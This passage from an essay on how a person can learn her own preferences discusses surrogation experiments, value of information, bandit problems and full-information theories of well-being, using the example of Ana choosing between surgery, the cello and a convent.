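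Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. As Time describes the experiment, one group saw his photograph and a profile with his height, home town, favourite film and so on. The other group saw a single number, which was how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him on a scale from 1 to 100. After predicting, every woman received the information she had missed, so that they all went into their dates knowing the same things. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the women who had predicted from the number made errors half as large as those who had predicted from the profile. (There were 33 women and eight men, but Gilbert and his colleagues count only 25 predictions. Presumably the first woman to meet each man supplied the rating.)

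In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and learned that it would place them in one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types before predicting how they would feel about each result. The others learned only how one student had felt on receiving the worst type. Everyone then received the worst type. Those who knew only the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings with 63 per cent less error.

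After the dates, 75 per cent of the women still thought that the profile would have given them a better prediction. In a summary of a National Science Foundation grant, the same researchers say that they later repeated the result with a Korean sample, which suggests that the preference for the profile is not confined to Americans. They also say that people trusted reports from friends more than reports from strangers, although the two were equally useful.

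Hearing that someone else enjoyed meeting a man may itself make a woman enjoy meeting him more, which could partly explain these results. Five-minute dates are also very different from careers. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) recommends the method for choosing a holiday, because anyone who has just come off a cruise ship can tell you about cruises. Ana would find it harder to get a fair sample of surgeons. If 100 people start surgical training, 40 hate it and leave, and the other 60 love it, everyone Ana meets on the ward will tell her they love the work, even though a newcomer has only a 60 per cent chance of loving it.

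Reports also become less useful the more people's reactions differ. Almost everyone dislikes an insulting description of their personality, so one person's reaction is a good guide to another's. But if half of all women would be happy in a convent and half would be miserable, and nobody could predict which, Ana would learn almost nothing about herself from one nun's report.

### Trying things out

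Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, explain what imagination can and cannot correct. If two equally full glasses, one wide and one thin, are both tipped, the wide one spills first. People often get this wrong when asked, but they often get it right if they close their eyes and turn their hands as though holding the glasses. The exercise uses knowledge they already had but couldn't state.

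A golfer who imagines a swing predicts where the ball would go from her current sense of how she swings. If that sense is biased to the left, every swing she imagines will have the same bias. She needs to hit some real balls, notice that they land further to the right than she had imagined, and adjust. Similarly, if Ana's picture of surgery leaves out the paperwork, she can imagine a hundred days on the ward and still not learn about it.

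The economist Charles Plott proposed in his *discovered preference hypothesis* of 1996 that people have underlying preferences but need experience and feedback before their choices express them. He describes three stages. At first, people choose impulsively and somewhat at random. With practice and real incentives, their choices become more consistent. Finally, they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally.

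If Plott is right, many inconsistencies in the laboratory are beginners' errors and should fade with practice. In 2005 he and Kathryn Zeiler trained people in the pricing procedure before an experiment with coffee mugs, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was no longer significant. But a gap remained for lottery tickets when Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used the same procedure in 2011. Practice also didn't remove the effect of the first price in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment, so people can become more consistent without discovering a preference they already had.

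### Why free information can't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent should never expect to do worse by gathering information before it chooses, provided the information is free. Suppose Ana is certain that surgery would be worth 0.6 to her. She thinks the cello is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. If she has to choose today, she should choose surgery.

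Suppose she could find out, free and at once, which of the two values the cello has. If it is 1, she will take the cello, and if it is 0.1, she will take surgery. Before finding out, she expects half of 1 plus half of 0.6, or 0.8. That is 0.2 more than the 0.6 she expects if she chooses surgery now. This difference is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

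The general proof is short. Let *a* be an act, *u*(*a*) its utility, and *e* one of the things that Ana might learn, with probability P(*e*). Then

Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) · E[*u*(*a*) | *e*] = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)].

On the left, Ana learns *e* and then picks the best act given *e*. In the middle, she has to pick one act and stick to it whatever she learns. The left side can't be smaller than the middle, because she could always ignore what she learned and pick that same act. The right side is what she can expect if she chooses today. The left and right sides are equal if some act would be best whatever she learned, and in that case the information is worth nothing to her.

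The theorem is about expectations, so Ana may still be unlucky. She might hear an orchestra on its one bad night and give up a career she would have loved. The theorem also assumes that the information takes no money or time to get, and that the options remain open afterwards. They would not if the prioress withdrew her invitation on hearing about the summer in the hospital. Ana must also expect to revise her beliefs correctly and then choose what is best by her present standards. If she knew that a charming conductor would talk her into a bad choice, she might sensibly stay away from rehearsals. Finally, the theorem assumes that finding out leaves her tastes unchanged. Some trials change them, and then Ana can't assume that she will still want what she wants now when she makes the final choice.

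### Why a sensible agent stops trying

Most trials require giving something up, if only the time Ana could have spent on an option she already knew she liked. Statisticians study this problem with the *two-armed bandit*, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. In the simplest version, the player knows how well one lever pays and has never pulled the other. Whenever she pulls the unknown lever, she learns something about it but gives up what the known lever would have paid.

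Let the known option pay 0.6 in every period. The untried option pays 1 in every period with probability 0.1, and otherwise pays nothing, and a single trial reveals which. Someone with *n* periods left has two plans to compare:

- If she stays with the known option, she gets 0.6*n*.
- If she tries the other option first, there is a 0.1 chance that it is good, and she then gets 1 in all *n* periods. There is a 0.9 chance that it is worthless, and she then loses one period and gets 0.6 in each of the remaining *n* − 1. Her expected total is 0.1*n* + 0.9 × 0.6 × (*n* − 1), or 0.64*n* − 0.54.

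Trying is better when 0.64*n* − 0.54 is more than 0.6*n*, that is, when *n* is more than 13.5. With 14 periods left, she can expect 8.42 from trying and 8.40 from staying, so trying is slightly better. With 13 left, the figures are 7.78 and 7.80, so she should stay.

Every agent who reasons correctly and has 13 periods left will therefore not try the second option. For one in ten of them, it would have been better and given them a total of 13 instead of 7.8, but none of the agents will ever find out whether this was true for them. Similarly, Ana may never have tried the convent because she dislikes convents, or because she only heard about this one at fifty-five.

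Even with unlimited time, an agent may never settle on the better option if it discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with the example of a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each of two prices, and can learn about a price only by charging it. He proved that a shop that experiments optimally will eventually settle on one price, and that there is some chance it will settle on the worse one forever. Two identical shops facing identical customers could therefore end up charging different prices permanently.

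Suppose, for example, that each month on the ward is worth 1 to Ana if it is good and 0 if it is bad. She has no idea what proportion of months would be good, so she treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The cello is reliably worth 0.6 a month. She will live forever, but each month counts for only nine-tenths as much as the one before. Staying with the cello is then worth 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6 in total.

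At first, trying the ward for a month is worth more than that, so she tries it. She can expect a total of 6.2 if she stays for good after a good month and returns to the cello after a bad one.

Suppose the first month is bad. Ana now expects only a third of future months to be good. Even if one more month were certain to reveal the true proportion, her expected total from that point would be about 5.93, less than the 6 she can have from the cello. So she goes back to the cello and never returns to the ward. Yet the true proportion might have been 0.7, which would make the ward the better choice. In that case the first month still had a 30 per cent chance of being bad, so at least three in ten people exactly like her would permanently give up the better life after one month, and they would be right to do so on the evidence they had.

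The opposite error would tend to correct itself, because if the ward were worse than it first seemed, Ana would stay and learn more about it. She stops collecting evidence only when an option looks bad, so her mistaken dislikes last longer than her mistaken likes. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

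Kevin Cooke applied the same reasoning to tastes in 2017, with a model of an agent who is unsure of her preferences and learns about them by consuming things. Whatever she tries today is valuable both as an experience and because it helps her choose better later. She may therefore pick the dish she expects to like less if she knows little about it and will be eating at the same restaurant for years, but she has no such reason to pick it if she won't be coming back.

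This makes it harder to infer Ana's values from her choices, even with a complete notebook of them. If she picks the ward over the orchestra, she may prefer surgery, or she may already know all about orchestras and be curious about the ward.

In a 2020 theory by Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig, people are less likely to learn whether they like something if they are impatient, poor, averse to risk or near the end of their lives. The same is true if the thing is rare or expensive, comes only in large quantities, or seems unappealing at first. Preferences eventually settle, but not necessarily on the true ones. In an online experiment, participants learned roughly as the theory predicted, with the expected biases, but even less efficiently.

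All three of Ana's careers belong on that list of things people don't get round to trying. Each can only be tried by making a large commitment. Ana can't, for example, sample a small amount of surgical training.

### A strike and a coin

These models explain why an agent might rationally explore very little. Two field studies suggest that people explore even less than they should.

In February 2014, a two-day strike closed many London Underground stations, and commuters had to find other routes to work. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems (2017) used electronic travel card records to compare commuters whose journeys were disrupted with those whose were not. After the strike, about one in twenty of the disrupted commuters kept to a new route, which they could have tried before. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that some commuters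 had trusted the map and never checked it.

Larcom and his colleagues doubt that the time and effort of searching can explain this. The bandit calculation suggests why. With the same payoffs as before, but only a 1 in 100 chance that the untried option is better, a trial is worth making when at least 149 periods remain, and most commuters have more mornings than that ahead of them. However, about 95 per cent of the disrupted commuters did not switch for good, and many of them may already have had the best route. Commuters also learned about trains from the strike rather than about their own tastes, since they already knew that they wanted to arrive sooner.

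Steven Levitt's study (2021) comes closer to Ana's problem. He set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a virtual coin, with one side for making a change and the other for carrying on as before. They tossed it more than 20,000 times, on questions such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship. Levitt sent them surveys two and six months later.

People who had made an important change were happier than those who had not, but that alone is weak evidence that the change made them happier, since people may be more willing to resign when they have something good to go to. The coin toss allowed a better comparison. Chance alone decided the result, so people whose coin came up for a change and people whose coin came up for staying put should have been alike at the start. The first group was more likely to make the change, and six months later they were happier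 on average than the second. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about decisions that could change their lives. This would fit the Texas study, in which assistant professors expected failure to hurt more than it seems to have.

The coin tossers, though, were volunteers undecided enough to consult a website, so the result can't be extended to people who are content where they are or have good reasons to stay. Many never answered the later surveys, and if people whose changes went badly were less likely to reply, the average would overstate the benefit of making a change. Levitt also measured happiness, which is an uncertain guide to what a person values.

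He could compare two large groups of people, but no one in either group could make that comparison for herself. A woman who left medicine because of the coin, and is glad she did, has six months' experience of her new life but no first-hand knowledge of the six months of medicine she would otherwise have had.

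## What a fully informed self would want

The woman who left medicine knows only one of her two possible lives first-hand. On a full-information account, what is good for her depends on what a version of her who knew both would want. Sidgwick's definition is an early example. Rawls, Brandt, Harsanyi, Lewis and Railton later gave their own definitions, which differ on what the improved version of a person has to know and how learning it may change her desires.

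### Four definitions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defines a person's good through her plan of life. A plan must first satisfy some principles of rational choice, such as using effective means to her ends. Several plans will usually pass. The best of these for Ana is the one she would choose with *deliberative rationality*. This means that she reviews what it would be like to carry out each plan, given all the relevant facts, and so finds the one that would best achieve her more fundamental desires. Rawls assumes that she reasons without error and has no misconceptions about what she really wants, but Ana was hoping to find that out by doing the survey.

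Rawls accepts that the result may be odd. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and concedes that a good life for this man would centre on counting grass.

In Rawls's definition, the facts help Ana find the plan that best serves her fundamental desires, whereas in Richard Brandt's they can remove the desires themselves. *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a process that Brandt calls *cognitive psychotherapy*, which needs no therapist. A person repeatedly brings to mind the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, without anyone praising, scolding or rewarding her. Her desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. In a phrase that Loeb quotes, the standard is "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

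Brandt thought that people acquire many desires and aversions by association. If a dog bit Ana when she was three, she may fear all dogs, and the fear should fade if she repeatedly reminds herself, around calm dogs, that very few dogs bite. Brandt meant this process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, to apply to larger decisions too. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses his example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts, whereas Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information.

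The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's *true preferences* as those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition would let him set aside Ana's choice of the convent on the feverish night after a funeral, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule has to count. For moral reasons, he also wanted to exclude some preferences when adding up the good of society, however well informed they are. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes his list of "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". If a fully informed Ana still wanted a rival cellist to break her wrist, Harsanyi would not count that wish, but it could still be one of her true preferences.

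David Lewis defined value in general, not only what is good for one person. His definition comes from *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium on whether value can be analysed as a disposition to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions. According to Lewis, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing, for him, is to desire to desire it. An unwilling addict desires the drug but wishes he didn't, so he doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Sobel notes that this requires completely accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis also has to say who "we" are, since people may differ in what they would value.

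These definitions can give different answers for the same person. Suppose Ana's family praised her as a child only when she came first, and she still badly wants people to admire her, though she would be glad to stop caring. After one complete and careful survey of the three lives, she would still want admiration and would choose surgery, because surgeons impress her relatives more than cellists do. If she then reminded herself every evening for a year how little admiration has done for her famous uncle, her desire for it would fade and she would choose the cello. Throughout, she would wish that prayer attracted her more.

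By Rawls's definition, surgery is best for this Ana because it best achieves her fundamental desires. By Harsanyi's, surgery is also what she truly prefers, if she is in the right frame of mind. By Brandt's, her wish for admiration is irrational and the cello is better. Lewis's definition doesn't select a career. If "we" means only Ana, his definition implies that a love of prayer matters to her in a way that admiration does not, even if she never acts on that love.

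### Why Railton added an advisor

What a fully informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what is good for her uninformed self. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a summer on the surgical ward, because she already knows everything she could learn there, but the actual Ana might benefit from it greatly. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. This love has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life good.

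Peter Railton avoids the problem by treating the informed self as an advisor. He defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. In an example from Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in that state. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for the actual Lonnie, even though the informed Lonnie isn't thirsty.

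Railton and Lewis both use desires about desires, but in different ways. Lewis's Ana imagines a life fully and finds that she wants to want it. Railton's advisor is an informed Ana who has wishes about a different, less informed Ana. Suppose the informed Ana has no stage fright, because she knows what it is like to give ten thousand concerts, and would choose the cello for herself. She also knows that the actual Ana shakes too badly at auditions to get a place in any orchestra and would be miserable teaching scales. She might therefore want the actual Ana to become a surgeon.

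### What an advisor could pass on

Railton's definition leaves open how the advisor should get from her own wishes to her wishes for Ana. Shemmer observes that an informed self might want leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self out of perversity. We can't rule this out by requiring the advisor to be benevolent, because being benevolent towards Ana means wanting what is good for her, which is what the definition is supposed to explain. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, preserve Ana's autonomy in a minimal sense, and give a definite answer.

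He then considers someone who is about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, which she dislikes, thinking that it is gin. There are several ways to understand what her advisor wants:

- The advisor wants her to stop wanting the drink now. But nothing she knows would explain the change, so this amounts to wishing a sudden break in her psychology.
- The advisor imagines that she has all the advisor's information, and wants her to have the desires that suit someone in that position. But then she is no longer any different from the advisor, and the reason for having an advisor disappears.
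- The advisor wants her to lose the desire when she hears that this is the advice. That is more natural, but she still needs a reason to follow it.

Shemmer therefore settles on a version in which the advisor may recommend only what she could justify to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. Advice about the lemonade meets this requirement, since anyone can check what is in the glass. Advice about tastes is harder to justify. Suppose the actual person has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and the advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the advisor's preference gives the actual person no reason to want vanilla, unless vanilla serves some goal she already has or should have. The advisor also cannot appeal to a general desire for pleasure, because the theory was meant to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desires.

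Even a suitable goal may not help. If the advisor reports that mangoes give exactly the delight the actual person already seeks in a certain ice cream, nobody can check that the two delights feel the same. The advisor's tastes may also keep changing as she lives on, and advice based on them would have to change too.

Shemmer illustrates the problem with these limits using the example of a man who goes to see a good Bond film. He wanted an action film, but watching this one makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. Most people would say he should have seen a drama. His advisor knows how the evening will go, but cannot justify recommending a drama beforehand to someone who wants an action film and is about to see a good one. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either this account of a person's good or our intuition about the film.

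Shemmer may be too pessimistic about what the advisor could justify. The women at the speed-dating event made better predictions from a stranger's rating than from a profile, although nobody could directly compare their feelings with the stranger's. If an advisor had correctly predicted how much the man would enjoy his last hundred evenings out, the man would have good evidence about the next one. That evidence would give him a reason to change films only if he already cared about enjoying his evening. Most filmgoers do, but Shemmer doesn't allow the advisor to assume that.

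### Knowing every option and making every choice

Ana's notebook of choices could be complete even if every entry recorded what she would choose while mistakenly believing that surgeons finish work at three. She could also have full information about the three careers but choose between them only once. Exploring all her choices is therefore different from having informed preferences, although exploring is one way to get information.

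| | Exploring all choices | Having informed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The options Ana imagines, tries or chooses from | What Ana knows, and how clearly she grasps it |
| Who judges | Ana as she is, or as the trial has left her | An informed Ana, who in Railton's version judges on behalf of the actual one |
| Evidence of value, or what makes it so | Usually evidence | On full-information accounts, what makes something good for her |
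| Whether anyone must carry it out | Yes, if Ana is to learn from it | No, since only what she *would* want matters |

Sidgwick's definition has elements of both columns, because under it Ana foresees the consequences of every course of action open to her and then makes one choice.

### The same facts, seen differently

Full-information accounts give a definite answer only if the facts affect Ana in a definite way. Velleman argues that they don't, because the same facts can be represented in different ways, and some representations move a person more than others.

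Suppose the nuns keep silence for four hours a day. Ana can picture a cloister under snow, picture a closed door with nobody behind it to talk to, or work out that the silence would total about 58,000 hours over forty years. All three representations may be accurate and as vivid as she likes. If the snow makes her want to join and the total makes her want to stay away, telling her to represent the facts vividly doesn't determine what she would want. Telling her to use every representation doesn't determine it either, because she would have to take them in some order and dwell on each for some length of time, and both could affect what she wants.

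A defender could count only the preferences Ana would have under every accurate representation. If she would choose the cello over the convent however she pictured the silence, Velleman's point doesn't affect that comparison. But this rule would leave some pairs of lives unranked, as happened when Bernheim and Rangel kept only the rankings that no choice contradicted.

Allan Gibbard raised a different worry in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990): vivid facts may spoil harmless desires. Someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people as they digest their food might no longer want to eat in company. Ana enjoys Sunday lunch with her family, but she might stop going if she concentrated on her relatives' digestion every week. Her desire for lunch would then fail Brandt's test, although nothing seems wrong with it. Brandt can't easily dismiss the digestive facts as irrelevant, because he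 counts information as relevant if having it in mind would make a difference to the desire.

Adrian Piper similarly objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, with enough repetition, a person could extinguish almost any desire. Brandt replied that he had kept "some touch with reality", since a desire counts as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation *would actually* weaken it. Piper answers that a claim about what would happen is still hypothetical, so Brandt has not separated the desires that people would really lose from those they could conceivably lose. This seems too quick, because whether a year of unpleasant thoughts would put Ana off lunch depends on her psychology, and they might not. But if they would, Brandt's theory still counts her desire for lunch as irrational. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* also argues that Brandt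 confuses conditioning with reasoning. Cognitive psychotherapy may distinguish healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but that is not the same as distinguishing rational from irrational ones.

### Enoch's challenge

These objections concern what full information would do to Ana. In *Why Idealize?*, Enoch asks why a philosopher who bases value on desire should replace her actual desires with informed ones at all. The argument covers every theory that explains value, reasons or morality by people's responses under ideal conditions. It has five premises:

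1. The ideas that lead philosophers to base a person's good on her desires concern the actual person. Railton, for example, wants Ana's good to engage her and suit her. A philosopher who starts from such an idea and then turns to informed desires needs a separate reason for doing so.
2. The natural reason for improving a procedure is to detect an independent truth more reliably, as when Ana charges her watch. A philosopher who thinks that the desires *make* something good can't give this reason.
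3. It isn't enough that informed desires lead to more plausible verdicts. Many possible theories would do that, and adjusting a theory until its verdicts look right is ad hoc.
4. Ordinary practice doesn't supply the reason either. Lewis pointed out that people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. But Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about its value.
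5. Nobody has offered a better reason.

Enoch concludes that these philosophers face a dilemma. They can justify using actual desires, but those give the wrong answers, since people can want a drink that is poisoned or a marriage that is doomed. Informed desires give better answers, but the only good justification for using them is one these philosophers have given up. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to *revise* the ordinary concept of value, who may keep the useful parts of ordinary practice without the belief behind it. This exception is large because, as Sobel notes, many prominent defenders of informed desires, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, offered their theories in that spirit.

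Sobel rejects the fifth premise. He gives Ana information to make sure she is responding to the option itself. If she wants to be a surgeon because she thinks the day ends at three, then in one sense she wants a job that doesn't exist. There is an independent fact for her to get right about what surgery would be like for her, but that fact doesn't include whether surgery is good.

He compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. None of this requires the tester to know which flavour she should like.

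This also answers part of Gibbard's worry. A guest at Sunday lunch doesn't see anyone's digestion, so Ana can know exactly what lunch would be like without picturing digestion, and Sobel's reason for idealizing doesn't require her to dwell on it. Velleman's three pictures of silence are a bigger problem, because each could match some hour of life in the convent.

Sobel also disputes the first premise. We don't usually feel that a good is alien to us merely because we didn't know we would like it. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because it might create new desires. Enoch's starting point would also give authority to *every* desire a person actually has, including those she disowns. Someone who hates her craving for cigarettes could reasonably find that craving more alienating than a taste for butter pecan ice cream she hasn't discovered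 yet.

Another explanation of the ice cream test is that the taster may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and tasting only told her which one it was. Donald Hubin defends a theory of this kind, in which only a person's actual intrinsic desires count. If Ana became a surgeon and was disappointed, her disappointment would be a *sign* that she had never wanted surgery for its own sake. This theory would suit Ana, because her explorations could detect something already in her, without any values that exist independently of what she wants. Enoch objects that Hubin also needs a reason for favouring some actual desires over others. Sobel thinks this objection shows how extreme Enoch's starting point is. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

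### Settling for less than full information

Sobel admits that his reason for idealizing depends on idealization giving Ana an accurate forecast of her options. If no idealization could forecast every possible life, that would count against definitions that require such a forecast. Fumagalli avoids this problem by setting a weaker requirement. He distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and considered judgement about her options and circumstances. He thinks theories based on ideal preferences are untenable, but that satisfying a person's informed preferences can plausibly constitute her welfare, even if those preferences are not completely informed or perfectly consistent.

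Fumagalli can answer Infante and colleagues much as Beck did, because he can check whether Ana's preferences meet his conditions without supposing that she had a consistent set from the start. He also doesn't need a precise answer in every case, since plausible upper and lower limits on someone's price for a mug may be enough. People who discover that their choices are circular are often willing to revise them, so some inconsistencies can be repaired with the person's agreement.

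The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that finding out what people would prefer if they were informed is different from finding out what is good for them. Part of Fumagalli's answer is that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. Enoch could fairly ask how those payoffs are measured. If they are measured independently of what people prefer, informed preferences are only evidence of welfare, just as a charged watch is only evidence of the time. Fumagalli could say that the payoffs are measured by people's own goals, and one of his examples is that ill-informed choices prevent people from achieving their goals. But then some of those goals have to count before people are informed, much as Hubin's intrinsic desires do.

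Fumagalli's standard is at least one that Ana could meet. After a summer on the ward, a season in the orchestra and some months with the nuns, she could have informed preferences about the three careers without living any of them to the end. He allows the amount of information needed to vary with the person and the choice, so she would still have to judge whether one summer was enough.

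## Whether one self can compare all its possible lives

After a summer on the ward, Ana would know more about surgery than most medical school applicants, but a surgeon with thirty years' experience might say she still knew almost nothing. John Stuart Mill would have left the comparison to people who know both options. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposes that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, as long as they don't prefer it out of moral obligation. If they disagree, he accepts the majority's judgment.

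This works well enough for pleasures one person can easily have, such as a good dinner and a good book. But nobody has lived from twenty-five to sixty-five once as a surgeon and again as a cellist. Ana could look for someone who changed careers at forty-five, but that person has lived only half of each career, and experienced the second as someone who had given up the first.

Mill also noticed that experience can make someone unfit to judge. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which soon dies in people whose work never exercises it, and he didn't count the preferences of those who had lost it. If Ana gave up the cello at thirty and found concerts tedious at fifty, Mill could say she had lost a capacity, though she might say she had outgrown a taste.

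A full-information account replaces Mill's panel with one imaginary judge, an Ana who knows all three lives from the inside.

### Why Sobel thinks there is no such judge

Fifteen years before he answered Enoch, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. Much of his argument depends on how the judge gets to know the lives:

- Ana learns about them from reports. Some experiences teach things that no report can, so she doesn't know those lives well enough to rank them.
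- Ana lives them all, one after another.
  - If she remembers the earlier lives, the later ones feel different from how they would feel to someone who had lived only those.
  - If she forgets each life when it ends and gets all her memories back at the end, the views she held during the lives may conflict, and she may be unable to settle the conflict afterwards.

*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives an example of what goes wrong if a person remembers her earlier lives as she tries each new one. If all of them include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination can shock her only in the first. The problem is worse for Ana, because if she remembers forty years of concerts, she can't find out what it is like to enter the convent at twenty and never know what she gave up.

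Erasing her memory between lives solves that problem. But when the memories return, she will recall the convent as someone who also remembers her other lives, and Sobel argues that this can be very unlike having lived there. Her outlook may differ too much from the nun's for her to judge the nun's life properly. She might also go mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane through the procedure would be too unlike Ana to judge on her behalf.

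Sobel has two further worries. First, Ana's outlook changes with age, so she might give different advice at twenty and at fifty even if she were fully informed both times, and choosing either seems arbitrary. Second, a self who had known every kind of perfection might see the actual Ana as we might see our own future after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. That conclusion could be a reaction to the contrast and have little to do with how good Ana's life is.

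We could avoid these problems only by changing what the judge is like, but that could also change how the judge values things. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says that the limits a full-information account removes help to shape people's capacity to value things as they do. For example, Ana's choice is serious partly because she has only one life. Someone with thousands of lives could waste forty years in the wrong career and hardly mind.

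### A judge with no tastes of her own

Rosati doubts that the fully informed self would have a single point of view. As Norlin explains her argument, someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes in this way. An ordinary person has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference.

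Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. That seems fair, since actors and novelists do a little of this without losing their own preferences. But even if such a judge is possible, there may be many versions of her who disagree. Velleman points out that people can't know everything, so Ana's mind would have to change before she could, and many different changes would work. An Ana who never gets bored and an Ana who gets bored but forgets nothing might both learn all the facts and still want different things.

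Loeb adds that if Ana has to go over the same information many times before she takes it in, she may become bored, bitter or indifferent, and her final preference may depend on how many times she went over it.

Rosati also argues that the informed self may lack authority over the actual person. For example, suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her informed self needs empathy to know how this feels to them. If the actual woman has none, she may not care what her empathetic counterpart wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie simply because an imaginary self would love it.

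*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu) replies that becoming fully informed changes a person's motives for the better. The blunt woman might disagree, if she thinks that sympathy makes people dishonest. Sarch (2010) attacks Rosati's assumption that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and rejects five arguments that Rosati gives for it. If he is right, the informed self could still determine what is good for the blunt woman. But this wouldn't help someone who wants to know what she *values*, because she can't already value something she is incapable of caring about.

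### Three Anas vote

Suppose Ana does live all three lives, forgetting each one before the next. At the end of each life, she learns as much about the other two as she can take in, and then ranks all three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-Ana | surgeon | cellist | nun |
| Cellist-Ana | cellist | nun | surgeon |
| Nun-Ana | nun | surgeon | cellist |

Mill would let the majority decide. Surgery beats the cello by two votes to one, because surgeon-Ana and nun-Ana both prefer it. The cello beats the convent by two to one, and the convent beats surgery by two to one. Every life therefore loses to another, even though each Ana's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

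Holding the votes in sequence produces a winner, but which life wins depends on the order. If the Anas first choose between surgery and the cello, then vote between the winner and the convent, the convent wins. If they start with the cello and the convent, surgery wins, and if they start with the convent and surgery, the cello wins.

Perhaps only the two Anas who have lived the lives in question should vote on them. In this example that produces three draws, because each Ana prefers her own life. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, constructs a case in which the two always agree and there is still a circle. With Ana's careers, it looks like this:

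| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-Ana | nun | surgeon | cellist |
| Cellist-Ana | surgeon | cellist | nun |
| Nun-Ana | cellist | nun | surgeon |

Suppose Ana could become a surgeon, a cellist or a nun, and that for any two of these lives, the Anas who have lived them agree on which is better. They might prefer surgery to the cello, the cello to the convent, and the convent to surgery. Each life then ranks below another, so agreement between those with first-hand experience doesn't guarantee a best life.

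Rankings leave out how strongly each Ana feels. Here are some scores that fit the original three rankings:

| | Surgeon | Cellist | Nun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-Ana | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cellist-Ana | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Nun-Ana | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 12 |

The cello now clearly has the highest total. But adding the scores is valid only if a point means the same to all three women. If each of nun-Ana's points is worth two of anyone else's, the totals become 17, 20 and 21, and the convent has the highest.

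### Ways to rescue the comparison

Campbell avoids conflicting verdicts by asking the judge instead which life *felt* more satisfying. The judge is an idealized person who experiences each life without any memory of the others and afterwards recalls it as vividly as a dream. She then compares the lives two at a time. The more satisfying life gets two points and the other gets none, or each gets one if she can't tell which was more satisfying.

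The points deal with an awkward feature of near-ties. She may be unable to separate X from Y, or Y from Z, and yet be sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, which is a sensible order. (The same points would not help with the three voting Anas. Each life wins one vote and loses one, so all three would score 2.)

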